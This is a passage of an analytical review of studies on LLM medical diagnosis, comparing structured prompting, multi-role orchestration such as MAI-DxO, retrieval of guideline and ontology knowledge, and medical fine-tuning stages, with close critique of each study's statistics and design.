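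The other example contains a mistake. It raises the probability of Dressler syndrome, an inflammation around the heart after a heart attack, to 10%. It then gives 55% as the probability of "myocardial infarction", the heart attack itself, but concludes that the patient has Dressler syndrome. GPT-4's lower score with this prompt is therefore poor evidence against Bayesian reasoning itself.

Prescribed steps may still help a doctor check the answer. The researchers examined 100 of GPT-4's medical-style rationales and found false logic in 65% of those with wrong answers and 18% of those with correct ones. If those rates hold at 78% accuracy, about half of all flawed rationales would accompany a correct diagnosis, and about 11% of answers with a rationale free of false logic would be wrong. A doctor who finds a flaw therefore has reason to recheck the diagnosis but cannot conclude that it is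 wrong.

### Organising the findings first

Doctors usually sort a patient's story into history, examination and test results before considering diseases. In *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM's diagnostic capabilities*, Sonoda, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet do the same with text versions of 322 cases from the radiology quiz *Diagnosis Please*.

The baseline was a CoT prompt asking for the most likely disease and two alternatives. In the two-step version, the model first summarised the case under set headings, such as past medical history, laboratory results and imaging findings. It then received nearly the same CoT prompt, with access to both the original case and its summary. In another condition, the model received the summary in a new session, without the original case.

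| Condition | Top-1 accuracy | Top-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CoT | 56.5% (182 cases) | 66.5% (214) |
| Summary, then CoT with case and summary | 60.6% (195) | 70.5% (227) |
| CoT with summary only | 56.2% (181) | 65.5% (211) |

One of the 13 extra cases was a man with a recurrent rash and sudden neurological symptoms. With plain CoT, Claude diagnosed neuro-Behçet's disease and left the correct answer, neuro-Sweet disease, off its list. After writing the summary, it put neuro-Sweet disease first and noted that the patient lacked the mouth and genital ulcers typical of Behçet's.

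The two-step version solved 27 cases that plain CoT missed, and missed 14 that plain CoT solved. Sonoda and colleagues report a *p* value of 0.042 for this difference, but an exact version of the same test gives about 0.06. The top-3 result is stronger, with 18 cases improved, five worse, and an exact *p* value of about 0.01.

The summary alone did no better than the original text, so organizing the case cannot fully explain the improvement. The researchers suggest that the summary lost some information, or that seeing the case in two forms helped. Reading the findings twice might also have helped, but the researchers did not test a prompt that repeated the original case unchanged. The prompts also differed because only the summary instruction told the model to act as an experienced diagnostic radiologist.

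Small changes in wording can matter this much, as *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance* showed when its prompt mentioned the quiz. A four-point gain from organising the findings is plausible, but the test needs to be repeated with another model and with prompts that differ only in the summary.

### From findings to diseases and back

A doctor who suspects a disease can also reason in reverse, asking what else the patient should have if the suspicion is right. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models*, built a procedure called Dual-Inf around this check. It has three stages, each carried out by a language model:

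1. The forward stage reads the case and lists possible diseases, with the evidence for each.
2. The backward stage receives the list and recalls the usual symptoms and test results of each disease.
3. The examination stage compares the two, discards mistaken evidence, adds evidence that the forward stage missed, and flags any disease with fewer than three supporting points.

The procedure sends the flagged diseases back to the forward stage for up to five rounds of reconsideration. For the invented man with fever, a new murmur and haemorrhages under the nails, at least three findings support endocarditis. Acute rheumatic fever would explain the fever and the murmur but not the haemorrhages, so the procedure would flag it. The rule counts evidence without weighing it, so it could also flag a disease supported by one decisive test.

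Dual-Inf is not knowledge infusion because the model itself generates the added medical text, as in generated knowledge prompting. Incorrect information about a disease can therefore affect both the model's suggestion and its check. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and propose using stronger models or adding an external database.

Dual-Inf was tested on 560 cases from medical exercises, for which physicians had written lists averaging 4.6 possible diseases. With GPT-4, it scored 0.533, compared with 0.472 for self-consistency with five chains of reasoning. The published differences imply scores of about 0.440 for a single CoT answer and about 0.453 for a diagnostic prompt taken from Savage and colleagues. Compared with the single CoT answer, prescribing medical steps in one prompt added about 0.01, while the full Dual-Inf procedure added about 0.09. With GPT-4o and two open models,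 Dual-Inf beat self-consistency by 0.048 to 0.059.

These results are more consistent across models than any in the single-prompt studies, but their cause is less clear. If all three stages run in every round, Dual-Inf can call the model 15 times for one case, compared with five for self-consistency. Zhou, Lin and colleagues report that the full procedure did better than versions with parts removed, but removing a part also reduces computation, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

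The accuracy formula is also ambiguous because it divides correct diagnoses by the "total number of diagnoses", which could mean the physicians' list or the model's. If it means the physicians' list, Dual-Inf correctly identifies about 0.28 more diseases per case than self-consistency. If it means the model's list, Dual-Inf could score higher by deleting weakly supported diseases, without finding any that self-consistency missed.

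### One model as junior, senior and head doctor

Hospitals also divide reasoning between people. *Teaching Large Language Models to Think Like Clinicians*, a researcher's account of a method published in *Communications Medicine*, describes a single model that takes three roles in turn. As a junior doctor it proposes an interpretation, as a senior doctor it refines that interpretation, and as a head doctor it combines the earlier reasoning into a final explanation. A preprocessing step first divides the patient's notes into parts such as chief complaint, history and laboratory findings, much like the summary in the radiology study.

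The account reports consistent improvements in accuracy, reasoning quality and clinicians' trust across several models, several datasets and real hospital records. It gives no accuracy figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear. According to the account, dividing the notes was enough on its own to improve results dramatically, whereas a similar step gained Claude four points on the radiology quiz.

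In a hospital, the senior doctor catches mistakes partly because of years of experience that the junior lacks. A model has the same knowledge in the senior role as in the junior role. It may notice a slip on a second reading, but rereading won't fill a gap in its knowledge. It may also accept an early mistake, as o3-mini did on *ASCENT* when it had to build on its own earlier suspicions.

The method's only outside source of correction is an ontology, a structured catalogue of medical concepts and the relations between them, which it uses to validate diagnoses. According to the account, this check uses "established medical knowledge", which makes it a form of knowledge infusion. Any gain from the complete method could come from the three roles, the divided notes or the ontology, so it would not by itself show that a hospital's order of reasoning suits a language model.

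### MedPrompt across five clinical decisions

Worked examples can teach a sequence of steps without explicit instructions. MedPrompt, a prompting framework from 2023, combines such examples with two other techniques. The model first writes its own reasoning for a set of practice questions. For each new question, a program finds the practice questions closest in meaning and puts them in the prompt with their reasoning and answers. Finally, the model answers several times with the options in a different order each time, and the program combines the results to reduce any bias toward particular answer letters.

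MedPrompt had brought consistent gains on medical exams, mostly with OpenAI models. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, tried it on decisions that follow the order of a consultation. They took 36 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash with its built-in reasoning switched off. The models chose from lists of options for up to five tasks per case:

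| Task | Cases |
|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 36 |
| Essential immediate steps | 10 |
| Choice of diagnostic tests | 21 |
| Final diagnosis | 33 |
| Treatment | 31 |

At each stage, the prompt included the correct answers to all earlier stages. For the final diagnosis, it therefore listed the correct differential diagnosis and the appropriate tests, and all three models scored almost perfectly with a basic prompt. Because of these scores, the researchers left this task out of the MedPrompt comparison, so the study cannot show whether MedPrompt helps a model choose the final diagnosis.

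The clearest improvement was in choosing tests, the hardest task. GPT-4o rose from 30.8% to 50.7%, Llama gained 17.9 points and Gemini gained 13.5. But on differential diagnosis, GPT-4o fell from 71.1% to 56.0%, and Gemini also did much worse. Llama did much worse on treatment.

Chai and Zomorrodi also ran a version with randomly chosen examples. The most closely matched examples did not consistently work better, though only they substantially improved Gemini's choice of diagnostic tests. The researchers suggest that long, rigidly structured prompts may distract a model from the patient's case but give useful guidance on tasks where it lacks a strategy of its own. Their experiment cannot test this explanation because MedPrompt changes the reasoning, the examples and the order of options together, so the effect of each change on test selection and differential diagnosis is unknown.

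The samples are also very small. About 30% of the cases for each task served as practice questions, which left roughly 15 for choosing tests and 25 for differential diagnosis. GPT-4o's gain of 19.9 points is equivalent to answering three more cases perfectly, and its loss of 15.1 points is equivalent to answering just under four fewer. Only a few of the study's comparisons reached statistical significance.

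The way the researchers divided the cases may have put MedPrompt at a disadvantage, which could explain some of the decline on differential diagnosis. They asked each model to think step by step and placed the cases it answered correctly among the practice questions. Cases it got wrong went into the test set, unless the researchers needed more examples. The test set would then contain many cases the model had already gotten wrong when reasoning step by step, but none chosen because it had gotten them wrong with the basic prompt.

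Both results are hard to interpret because the main measure was recall, which doesn't penalize wrong options. A model that learned from the examples to order more tests would score higher even if many were unnecessary, and one that became more selective about possible diseases could score lower. The examples may also have taught the models how many tests the Manual usually lists.

### A simulated panel that chooses its own tests

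In all these experiments, the researchers chose what patient information the model received. Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) instead starts with a short description and has to request more through questions and tests. A separate model reveals a finding only on request. A better score may therefore come from collecting more useful evidence rather than from reasoning better about the same evidence.

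MAI-DxO prompts a language model to act like a panel of doctors. According to The Stack, the 2025 version has five roles: one tracks possible diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches costs, and one checks quality.

Microsoft published a peer-reviewed evaluation of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science* on 22 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex NEJM cases. Doctors found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%.

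The comparison with doctors is weak evidence of the panel's effect, because the underlying model might have beaten them alone. The relevant test runs the same model on the same cases with and without orchestration. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* stated in 2025 that orchestration had improved every model tested. The newer evaluation covered models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performed best. Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian news article *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors' Diagnoses in Complex Cases*, reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that orchestration added to it. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) notes that accuracy depends heavily on the model, and that the panel's gains were limited on emergency cases.

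The panel seems most useful when a case is difficult and the choice of tests is open. Lower costs may be as important a benefit as accuracy. A cheaper setting scored 81% on the complex cases, two points below the best result, and EconoTimes puts its estimated test cost at less than half that of the comparison systems. These estimates use prices assigned in a simulation, so they don't show that a hospital has saved money.

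The doctors in these comparisons worked under conditions unlike their normal practice. In the 2025 comparison, 21 British and American generalists solved 19.9% of the cases against MAI-DxO's 85%, but they had no search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI tools. In the 2026 evaluation, doctors who were allowed to use references did considerably better than those who weren't. They still worked alone, although such cases would normally go to specialists or a team.

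Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and compare its assessments with doctors' assessments. That would show how the whole system performs outside a simulation. To learn what the panel contributes, the researchers would also need to give the same cases to the underlying model with a plain prompt and the same freedom to order tests.

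## How much does medical knowledge supplied at the time of diagnosis help?

Retrieved passages and prewritten disease profiles can supply facts that a model lacks, but their effect on diagnosis ranges from harmful to modestly helpful. In the study with the most direct comparisons, the effect of adding a retrieved passage ranged from an eight-percentage-point decrease to a six-point increase in the share of patients whose disease appeared in the model's top ten diagnoses. Much of that variation depends on how clean the patient's notes are and whether the search comes before or after the reasoning.

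### From findings to a revised ranking

A system that uses outside knowledge can divide a diagnosis into five steps. For the invented man with fever and a new heart murmur, they might look like this:

| Step | Result for this patient | Knowledge that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the findings | Fever, night sweats, new murmur, haemorrhages under the nails | Standard medical terms for each finding |
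| Form candidate diseases | Endocarditis, rheumatic fever, myxoma | Passages that match the findings |
| Fetch knowledge on each | One entry per disease | The entries themselves |
| Check it against the patient | Rheumatic fever does not explain the haemorrhages, and nobody has taken blood cultures | Diagnostic criteria and tests that separate the candidates |
| Revise the ranking | Endocarditis first, pending blood cultures | Rules for when the evidence is sufficient |

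The timing of the search determines which mistakes it can correct. A search that runs before any reasoning uses the case itself as the query. It can bring up a disease the model would not have considered, but any irrelevant passage it retrieves stays in the prompt during every later step. A search based on the model's candidate diagnoses is more precise, but it will not retrieve an entry on endocarditis if the model never suspected that disease.

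A system can also supply knowledge in the middle of the reasoning, as in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, where a doubtful step triggers a search. Or it can supply knowledge after the model drafts an answer, to check that draft.

### Searching before or after the model reasons

*Integrating Chain-of-Thought and Retrieval Augmented Generation Enhances Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders of reasoning and retrieval on patients with rare genetic diseases. It tested Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a reasoning model of the same size. The models had to name either ten possible diseases or ten genes that could be responsible.

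The CoT prompt for disease diagnosis had five steps: classify the findings by organ system; consider age, sex and ethnicity; choose broad disease groups; rule out poor fits; and rank ten diseases. The search covered about 64,000 short passages from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary of abnormalities linked to diseases, and OMIM, a catalogue of genes and genetic disorders. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings, picked three passages, and a second model kept the best one.

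When retrieval came first, the system searched with the patient's note and the model then reasoned with the passage in its prompt. When reasoning came first, the model worked through its steps, and the system searched with the results, such as a list of standardised findings. These are the top-10 accuracies for one model on each task:

| Task and model | Notes (cases) | Direct answering | CoT alone | Retrieval, then CoT | CoT, then retrieval |
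|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, Llama 3.3 | Written by GPT-4 (845) | 32.7% | 33.7% | 37.9% | 34.2% |
| Disease, Llama 3.3 | Hospital, hand-picked (220) | 30.5% | 35.0% | 27.7% | 34.1% |
| Disease, Llama 3.3 | Hospital, Arcus database (868) | 22.0% | 26.5% | 22.5% | 30.3% |
| Gene, DeepSeek | Written by GPT-4 (845) | 11.7% | 41.2% | 42.1% | 41.5% |
| Gene, DeepSeek | Hospital, hand-picked (220) | 8.2% | 26.4% | 21.4% | 25.9% |
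| Gene, DeepSeek | Hospital, Arcus database (702) | 6.0% | 12.1% | 14.7% | 18.7% |

CoT alone put the right gene in DeepSeek's top ten for 41.2% of the notes written by GPT-4. Retrieval added about eight patients out of 845 when it came before CoT and three when it came after. Reasoning therefore accounts for almost the whole gain from the two combined methods, which the abstract highlights for exceeding 40%.

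The result was the opposite when the models had to name the disease from the same kind of notes. Chain-of-thought (CoT) alone barely helped Llama and didn't help DeepSeek, whose score went from 31.7% to 31.5%. Retrieval without CoT raised Llama's score to 37.1% and DeepSeek's to 37.9%.

On the hand-picked hospital notes, searching before reasoning lowered Llama's score for naming the disease by seven points and DeepSeek's by eight, compared with CoT alone. Reasoning before searching avoided most of this loss, but CoT without retrieval was still slightly better.

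Arcus is the only collection where retrieval after CoT clearly improved accuracy. Compared with CoT alone, it raised disease accuracy by 3.8 points for Llama and 5.2 for DeepSeek, and gene accuracy by 4.3 and 6.6 points. A simple test that treats the conditions as separate samples suggests that three of these four gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The published significance tests cover only top-1 accuracy on the notes outside Arcus, and they show no significant difference between CoT alone and retrieval after CoT.

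In Wang and colleagues' results across both models and all the notes, reasoning first had the highest top-10 accuracy in four of 14 comparisons, all on Arcus. This does not support the claim in their discussion that it "consistently outperformed all other methods".

### Why clean and noisy notes favour different orders

The notes written by GPT-4 average 298 words. GPT-4 wrote them from lists of HPO terms, so their wording was already close to one of the two reference works. A search using the whole note had a good chance of finding a relevant passage.

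The hand-picked hospital notes average about 1,600 words and the Arcus notes about 980, and much of that text is unrelated to the genetic disease. The embedding model represents each note as a single list of numbers, so a long account of feeding problems or past appointments can outweigh the findings that point to the disease. Models of this type also usually read only about 512 tokens, so the search may not have used most of a long note. The system kept only one passage, so a bad match left the language model with nothing useful.

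Reasoning before retrieval turns the note into a shorter query. When the researchers mapped the queries and passages by meaning, the queries written after reasoning lay close to the structured HPO entries, which list features by organ system. The queries made from raw notes lay among OMIM's longer case descriptions. This fits the explanation that reasoning filters the query, but the map does not show whether the passages were correct.

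It is less clear why retrieval after reasoning helped on Arcus but not on the other hospital notes. The team hand-picked those other notes for their clear labels and rich information, so diagnosing those patients may have required less outside knowledge. With only 220 cases, the study could also have missed a gain of several points.

The clean notes may make all methods look better than they would be in practice. One note described a girl with low muscle tone and delayed motor development, whose disease came from a variant in the gene ACTA1. Llama ranked ACTA1 sixth without help and first with retrieval. But the note also mentioned that genetic testing had confirmed a congenital muscle disorder, and that the condition generally has a dominant inheritance pattern. A doctor still looking for the gene would not have those hints.

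Results also vary with the model. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier rare-disease study in which retrieval raised GPT-3.5's score from 37% to 40%. CoT alone lowered it to 23%, and the two together gave 40%.

### Following a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph lets a system follow relations between concepts instead of matching whole passages. *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction* (Gao, 2025) describes DR.KNOWS, a system that does this with the Unified Medical Language System, a large US collection of medical vocabularies.

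A program first marks the concepts in a patient's note, such as fever, cough and sepsis. DR.KNOWS then looks up every concept directly linked to them in the graph. A neural network scores each path from a marked concept to a linked one by how well it fits the note, keeps the best paths and repeats the search from there. Two hops might lead from "sepsis" to "pneumonia and influenza". The best paths go into the language model's prompt. Because the graph has 4.5 million concepts and 15 million relations, a physician cut the 270 types of relation beforehand to the 107 most relevant to diagnosis, such as "causative agent of".

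Gao reports better diagnosis predictions with the paths than without them. The best scores came from T5, an older Google model, after further training on prompts that contained the paths. Because these scores reflect both retrieval and training, they do not show how much the paths would help a model without that training.

The task is also easier than diagnosing a new patient. The model reads a hospital progress note, including the doctor's assessment, and lists the patient's current problems. In the 1,005 intensive-care notes, about half of the medical concepts in the reference diagnoses already appeared in the input. In a second set of 4,815 notes, which Gao used for the graph search itself, over 99% did. A system can score well on such notes by picking out the right words from the input.

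### Retrieval for children's chest X-rays

*Evidence-Guided Diagnostic Reasoning for Pediatric Chest Radiology* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits diagnosis into two steps, as a hospital would. An image model trained on children's X-rays first lists abnormal findings. GPT-4o then receives the X-ray, the findings with a short description of each, the child's age and sex, and three passages retrieved from guidelines. It chooses among six categories: four lung diseases, "other disease" and "no finding".

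To measure each part's contribution, the researchers removed one part at a time and tested the rest on 500 images. Without retrieval, accuracy fell only from 0.879 to 0.870, but the F1 score fell from 0.782 to 0.614. Taken at face value, the F1 scores suggest that retrieval matters a great deal.

They are hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. Accuracy here appears to count each of the six categories as a separate yes/no judgement. If the model gives each image one label, a wrong label causes two errors in six judgements, because the model names one disease wrongly and misses another. With counts pooled over all categories, F1 should then be about

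1 − 3 × (1 − accuracy).

This formula gives 0.61 without retrieval, which matches the published score. It also comes within about 0.01 of the published scores for the other reduced versions and for all three models in the main results. For the full system in this experiment, however, it gives 0.64, while the published score is 0.782. The researchers may have averaged that score differently. Judging by accuracy, the system made roughly three more correct diagnoses per hundred images with retrieval, a difference that could be chance in a sample of 500.

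The number of passages made little difference. Accuracy was 0.874 with one passage, 0.879 with three and 0.871 with five. The version without retrieval still received outside knowledge in the written descriptions of the findings, so the experiment measures what guideline passages add to those descriptions.

### Checking each diagnosis against a disease profile

In *VeriDx*, Cao and Chen (2026) use knowledge mainly to check what the model has proposed. They compiled a profile of each disease from 2,563 respiratory guidelines and reference documents. Each profile lists the disease's typical findings, findings that count against it, similar diseases to rule out, important tests, and conditions for settling on the diagnosis.

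The model works through a case in three stages. After each of the first two, a verifier compares the model's list of diseases and planned tests with the matching profiles. The verifier can add a similar disease that the model missed or a test that the profile calls for, but it can remove a disease only if the patient's record contains evidence against it. Missing information does not count as evidence against a disease. If the invented patient has had no blood cultures, for example, the verifier would use the endocarditis profile to request them rather than rule out the disease.

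The researchers tested the system on 188 difficult respiratory cases from real patients, and a language model scored the answers. GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for the final diagnosis with the full system and 0.62 without the profiles. With profiles that specialists had written by hand, it scored 0.72, only 0.01 higher than with the automatically extracted ones. The full system raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.59 without verification to 0.71, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 0.60 to 0.70.

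This is the strongest result for supplied knowledge in a diagnostic task, and it comes from much newer models than most of the retrieval studies used. The gain of 0.09 is too large to be due to chance in which cases were sampled. But, as with MAI-DxO, part of the gain may come from collecting more evidence about the patient, because the system releases an early test result only if the plan includes that test, and later evidence only if it is relevant to the current diseases and tests.

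GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 without verification, 0.64 when the verifier could change only the disease list, 0.63 when it could change only the tests, and 0.71 when it could change both. Neither kind of change alone accounts for the whole improvement. Either can reveal new evidence about the patient, so these results do not show how much of the improvement came from medical knowledge and how much from patient information.

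In another experiment, the researchers replaced GPT-5.5's disease lists and test plans with those of specialists, and its accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.88, which suggests how much these intermediate steps matter. The specialists' lists probably included the correct disease in many cases, and their plans would have released the important test results.

Choosing the right test is part of diagnosis, so a profile that prompts a doctor to order that test is useful even if it does not improve the reasoning once the results are in. A hospital that already has all the results should expect a smaller benefit. To measure that smaller benefit, researchers would need to give the model the same test results with and without the profiles.

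### Large studies of medical question answering

The largest studies of medical retrieval bear only indirectly on diagnosis because they test question answering, which also covers treatment, drugs and basic science. Early findings were encouraging. On MIRAGE, a 2024 benchmark, retrieval improved accuracy by up to 18% over CoT, mostly with large models of that period such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, found much less benefit. They tested five open models on ten sets of questions, with four search methods and four sources: research abstracts, medical textbooks, Yahoo Answers and a collection of online consultations. On three multiple-choice sets, the average accuracies were:

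| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval, worst to best source |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75.7% | 68.6–72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 79.7–81.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 77.3–80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6% | 84.0–84.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4% | 82.3–86.9% |

Retrieval raised scores in two of the 20 combinations of model and source, by half a point at most. On questions that required a written answer, it changed scores only slightly, except on one set about research papers, where searching the research abstracts helped every model.

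The quality of the source made surprisingly little difference. On questions from the US licensing exam, the format closest to diagnosis, Llama 3.1 70B scored 89.1% without retrieval, 81.1% with textbooks and 91.7% with Yahoo Answers. Yahoo Answers is unlikely to contain better medical information than a textbook, which suggests that something other than the medical content, such as the length or style of the passages, affected the answers.

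*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) examined where retrieval fails. Eighteen medical experts reviewed answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B to 100 questions from patients and 100 exam-style cases. A search supplied 16 passages for each question or case.

Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and 15% of those for the exam-style cases. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. The longer cases contain many details of history and symptoms, which may make the search less accurate in the same way as the long hospital notes.

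The models were also poor at selecting relevant passages from those they received. 41% of the retrieved passages GPT-4o cited were relevant, and it cited about half of the relevant ones available. With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers without factual errors fell from 68% to 62%. Llama's share fell by one percentage point from a much lower level, and its answers also covered fewer of the essential facts.

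Relevant passages helped when the models used them. For essential facts supported by a passage that GPT-4o cited, the model's coverage rose from 68.2% without retrieval to 71.7% with it. Llama's coverage of such facts rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. When no passage supported the fact, Llama's coverage fell from 51.3% to 44.8% with retrieval.

### Better searches, and models with less to gain

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix the search. They trained a filter on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages. They also used the model's first answer, with its reasoning, as a new query, which is the same idea as reasoning before retrieval in the rare-disease study.

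Together, the two changes raised Llama 3.1 8B from 67.2% to 76.2% on licensing-exam questions and from 52.8% to 64.8% on Indian entrance-exam questions. GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on the Indian exams and 6.6 on a set of especially hard questions, but did not improve on the licensing exam, where it already scored 92.2%. These figures come from the best of six settings for the number of passages, so they probably overstate what a user would get with a setting chosen in advance.

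A simple calculation shows why strong models gain less. Suppose a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly without retrieval. If retrieval corrects a share *f* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*f* − *as*.

With hypothetical rates of 20% for *f* and 2% for *s*, a model that starts at 67.2% would gain about five points, while one that starts at 92.2% would lose a fraction of a point because it has few errors to correct and many correct answers to spoil.

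The rates depend on the model. A weak model has more errors to fix, but irrelevant text also misleads it more easily. In the experts' evaluation, 95.2% of GPT-4o's statements were correct when it cited an irrelevant passage, compared with 85.5% of Llama's. This could explain why the small models lost the most on the multiple-choice questions even though they had the most room to improve.

In other settings, retrieval reduces the performance of stronger models more. In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) built an offline assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. It runs on a phone, searches 87 guideline documents and gives three passages to Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters. This study also tests question answering, though many of the questions describe a patient.

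On HealthBench, a set of health questions with scoring criteria written by physicians, retrieval lowered the score of a 4-billion-parameter model by 0.01 and that of a 33-billion-parameter model by 0.10. Models of about the larger size scored around 0.26 without retrieval, so the larger model lost more than a third. Larger models scored higher on HealthBench mainly because their answers were more complete. With retrieval, the larger model may have kept to the three short passages it was given and left out correct advice it would otherwise have included. Multiple-choice questions would not reveal this loss, because the model only has to pick a letter.

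Improving the search did not help the small model either. On 312 patient cases from Kenya, a better embedding model raised the share of retrieved passages that were useful from 27% to 40%, but the answers still covered about 13% of the key facts. With the assistant's current, improved prompt, the answers covered 33% without retrieval and 28% with it. The guidelines contained at least one relevant passage for 96.5% of these cases, so missing documents cannot explain most of the problem.

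The positive and negative findings are compatible. Retrieval helped most when the model made many errors without it, the search found information specific to the case, and the question depended on detailed facts, such as the features of a rare disease. It did little or caused harm when a strong model could already answer correctly or when most of the retrieved text was irrelevant.

### Do models lack the knowledge or fail to apply it?

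In the rare-disease study, DeepSeek showed both problems. When it answered directly, its ten answers included the right gene for 11.7% of the clean notes, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it may know little about links between genes and symptoms. But CoT raised its score to 41.2% without supplying any outside facts, so DeepSeek must have already learned many of these links and failed to use them when it answered directly.

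Chain-of-thought reasoning made no difference to how well the model named the disease, while a retrieved passage raised its score by six points. This suggests that the model's errors came more from missing knowledge than from poor reasoning. However, the model may have just repeated a disease named in the passage.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested more directly whether models use the knowledge they are given. They chose 100 yes/no/maybe questions about medical research for which every search method had found passages that a language model judged sufficient to answer correctly. With the passages from one keyword search, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 41% to 66%, so it had lacked the information and could use it. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy went from 38% to 35%, even though the information was in its prompt.

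Mixing in 20 unrelated documents lowered Llama's score to 26% and Qwen's to 25%, both below their scores without retrieval. The unrelated documents also made the prompt much longer, so separating the effect of length from that of content would require further controls, such as random passages. The questions concern published research, so the exact percentages do not apply to diagnosis.

A more informative experiment would test the model's medical knowledge separately from its ability to diagnose a patient. Researchers could first ask the model which findings are typical of endocarditis, and then ask it to diagnose the man with the murmur. If it lists haemorrhages under the nails but misses the diagnosis, another passage on endocarditis is unlikely to add anything new. If it cannot list the typical findings, retrieval could supply them.

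## What changes when reasoning and medical knowledge are trained into the model?

In published comparisons, training a model on medical questions with worked answers has usually raised its scores more than training it on plain medical text. Most of these comparisons test models on exam questions rather than diagnosis, and nearly all add more data with each new stage of training.

### Four stages of training

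Developers usually start with a general model and train it further in up to four stages. They train it on medical text, then on instructions paired with good responses, then on worked reasoning, and finally with reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check.

In the first stage, the model predicts each token of a textbook or paper from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

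*L* = −Σ log *p*(*u<sub>i</sub>* | *u*<sub>1</sub>, …, *u*<sub>*i*−1</sub>),

where *u<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th token, *p* is the probability the model gave it, and the sum runs over the whole text. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.2 adds 1.61 to the loss, while one at 0.8 adds only 0.22. After many sentences that link new heart murmurs to endocarditis, the model assigns the word a higher probability in that context.

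The second stage uses the same formula but sums only over the response. For the invented patient, the instruction would be the vignette and the question, and the response would be "infective endocarditis". The model still receives the vignette as input, but the loss does not measure how well it predicts the vignette's wording, so training teaches it to answer such questions rather than write them.

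Training on worked reasoning also scores the model only on the response, which now includes the steps before the diagnosis. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning and answer, a checker compares the answer with the key, and training makes the text of successful attempts more probable. If the checker evaluates only the final answer, reasoning with a false step still receives full reward when it ends in the correct diagnosis.

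### Medical text and instruction examples

An early model illustrates the first two stages. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *PMC-LLaMA*, trained Meta's LLaMA on 4.8 million biomedical papers and 30,000 textbooks, with a little general text to preserve what it had learned earlier. They then trained it on 202 million tokens of instruction examples, made up of exam questions with explanations by ChatGPT, conversations between patients and doctors, and questions built from a knowledge graph.

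The table gives the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter model as each kind of material was added to its training. MedQA contains US licensing-exam questions, MedMCQA Indian entrance-exam questions, and PubMedQA questions about research abstracts.

| Training so far | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 45.5% | 51.4% | 76.4% |
| + papers and textbooks | 48.2% | 54.2% | 77.1% |
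| + explained exam questions | 49.3% | 54.6% | 77.2% |
| + conversations | 54.4% | 55.8% | 77.0% |
| + knowledge-graph questions | 56.4% | 56.0% | 77.9% |

Training on the medical text raised the MedQA score by 2.7 points, and training on the instruction examples raised it by another 8.2. The largest gain, about 65 more correct answers out of 1,273 questions, came from adding the conversations, even though they don't resemble exam questions. Wu and colleagues attribute this gain to the greater variety of questions. On MedMCQA, the medical text raised the score more than all the instruction examples combined.

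The type of training text also mattered. In the smaller 7-billion-parameter version, training on papers alone barely changed the MedQA score and lowered the PubMedQA score from 73.4% to 69.5%. Adding textbooks raised the PubMedQA score to 74.6%, even though they contained about 4 billion tokens, compared with over 75 billion in the papers.

Every row uses the same base model, but the amount of data and training varies. No version was trained on an equal amount of non-medical text or on extra instruction examples of a single kind, so the gain from conversations might have come from more practice at following instructions. The first two versions couldn't follow instructions at all, so the researchers had to train them on the benchmarks' own practice questions before testing them, and their scores partly reflect that practice.

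### Worked reasoning, then rewards for correct answers

HuatuoGPT-o1 added the last two stages. In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) started with 192,000 exam questions. They dropped those that three small models all answered correctly and rewrote the rest as open questions with one correct answer, which left about 40,000 problems.

For half of the questions, GPT-4o wrote a chain of reasoning and an answer, then checked the answer. If it was wrong, the program picked one of four strategies at random: try a new path, go back to an earlier step, verify the current reasoning, or correct it. This repeated until the answer was right or the attempts ran out. GPT-4o then rewrote the whole search, including the mistakes, as continuous text with phrases such as "wait" and "hmm", and the new model learned from these texts.

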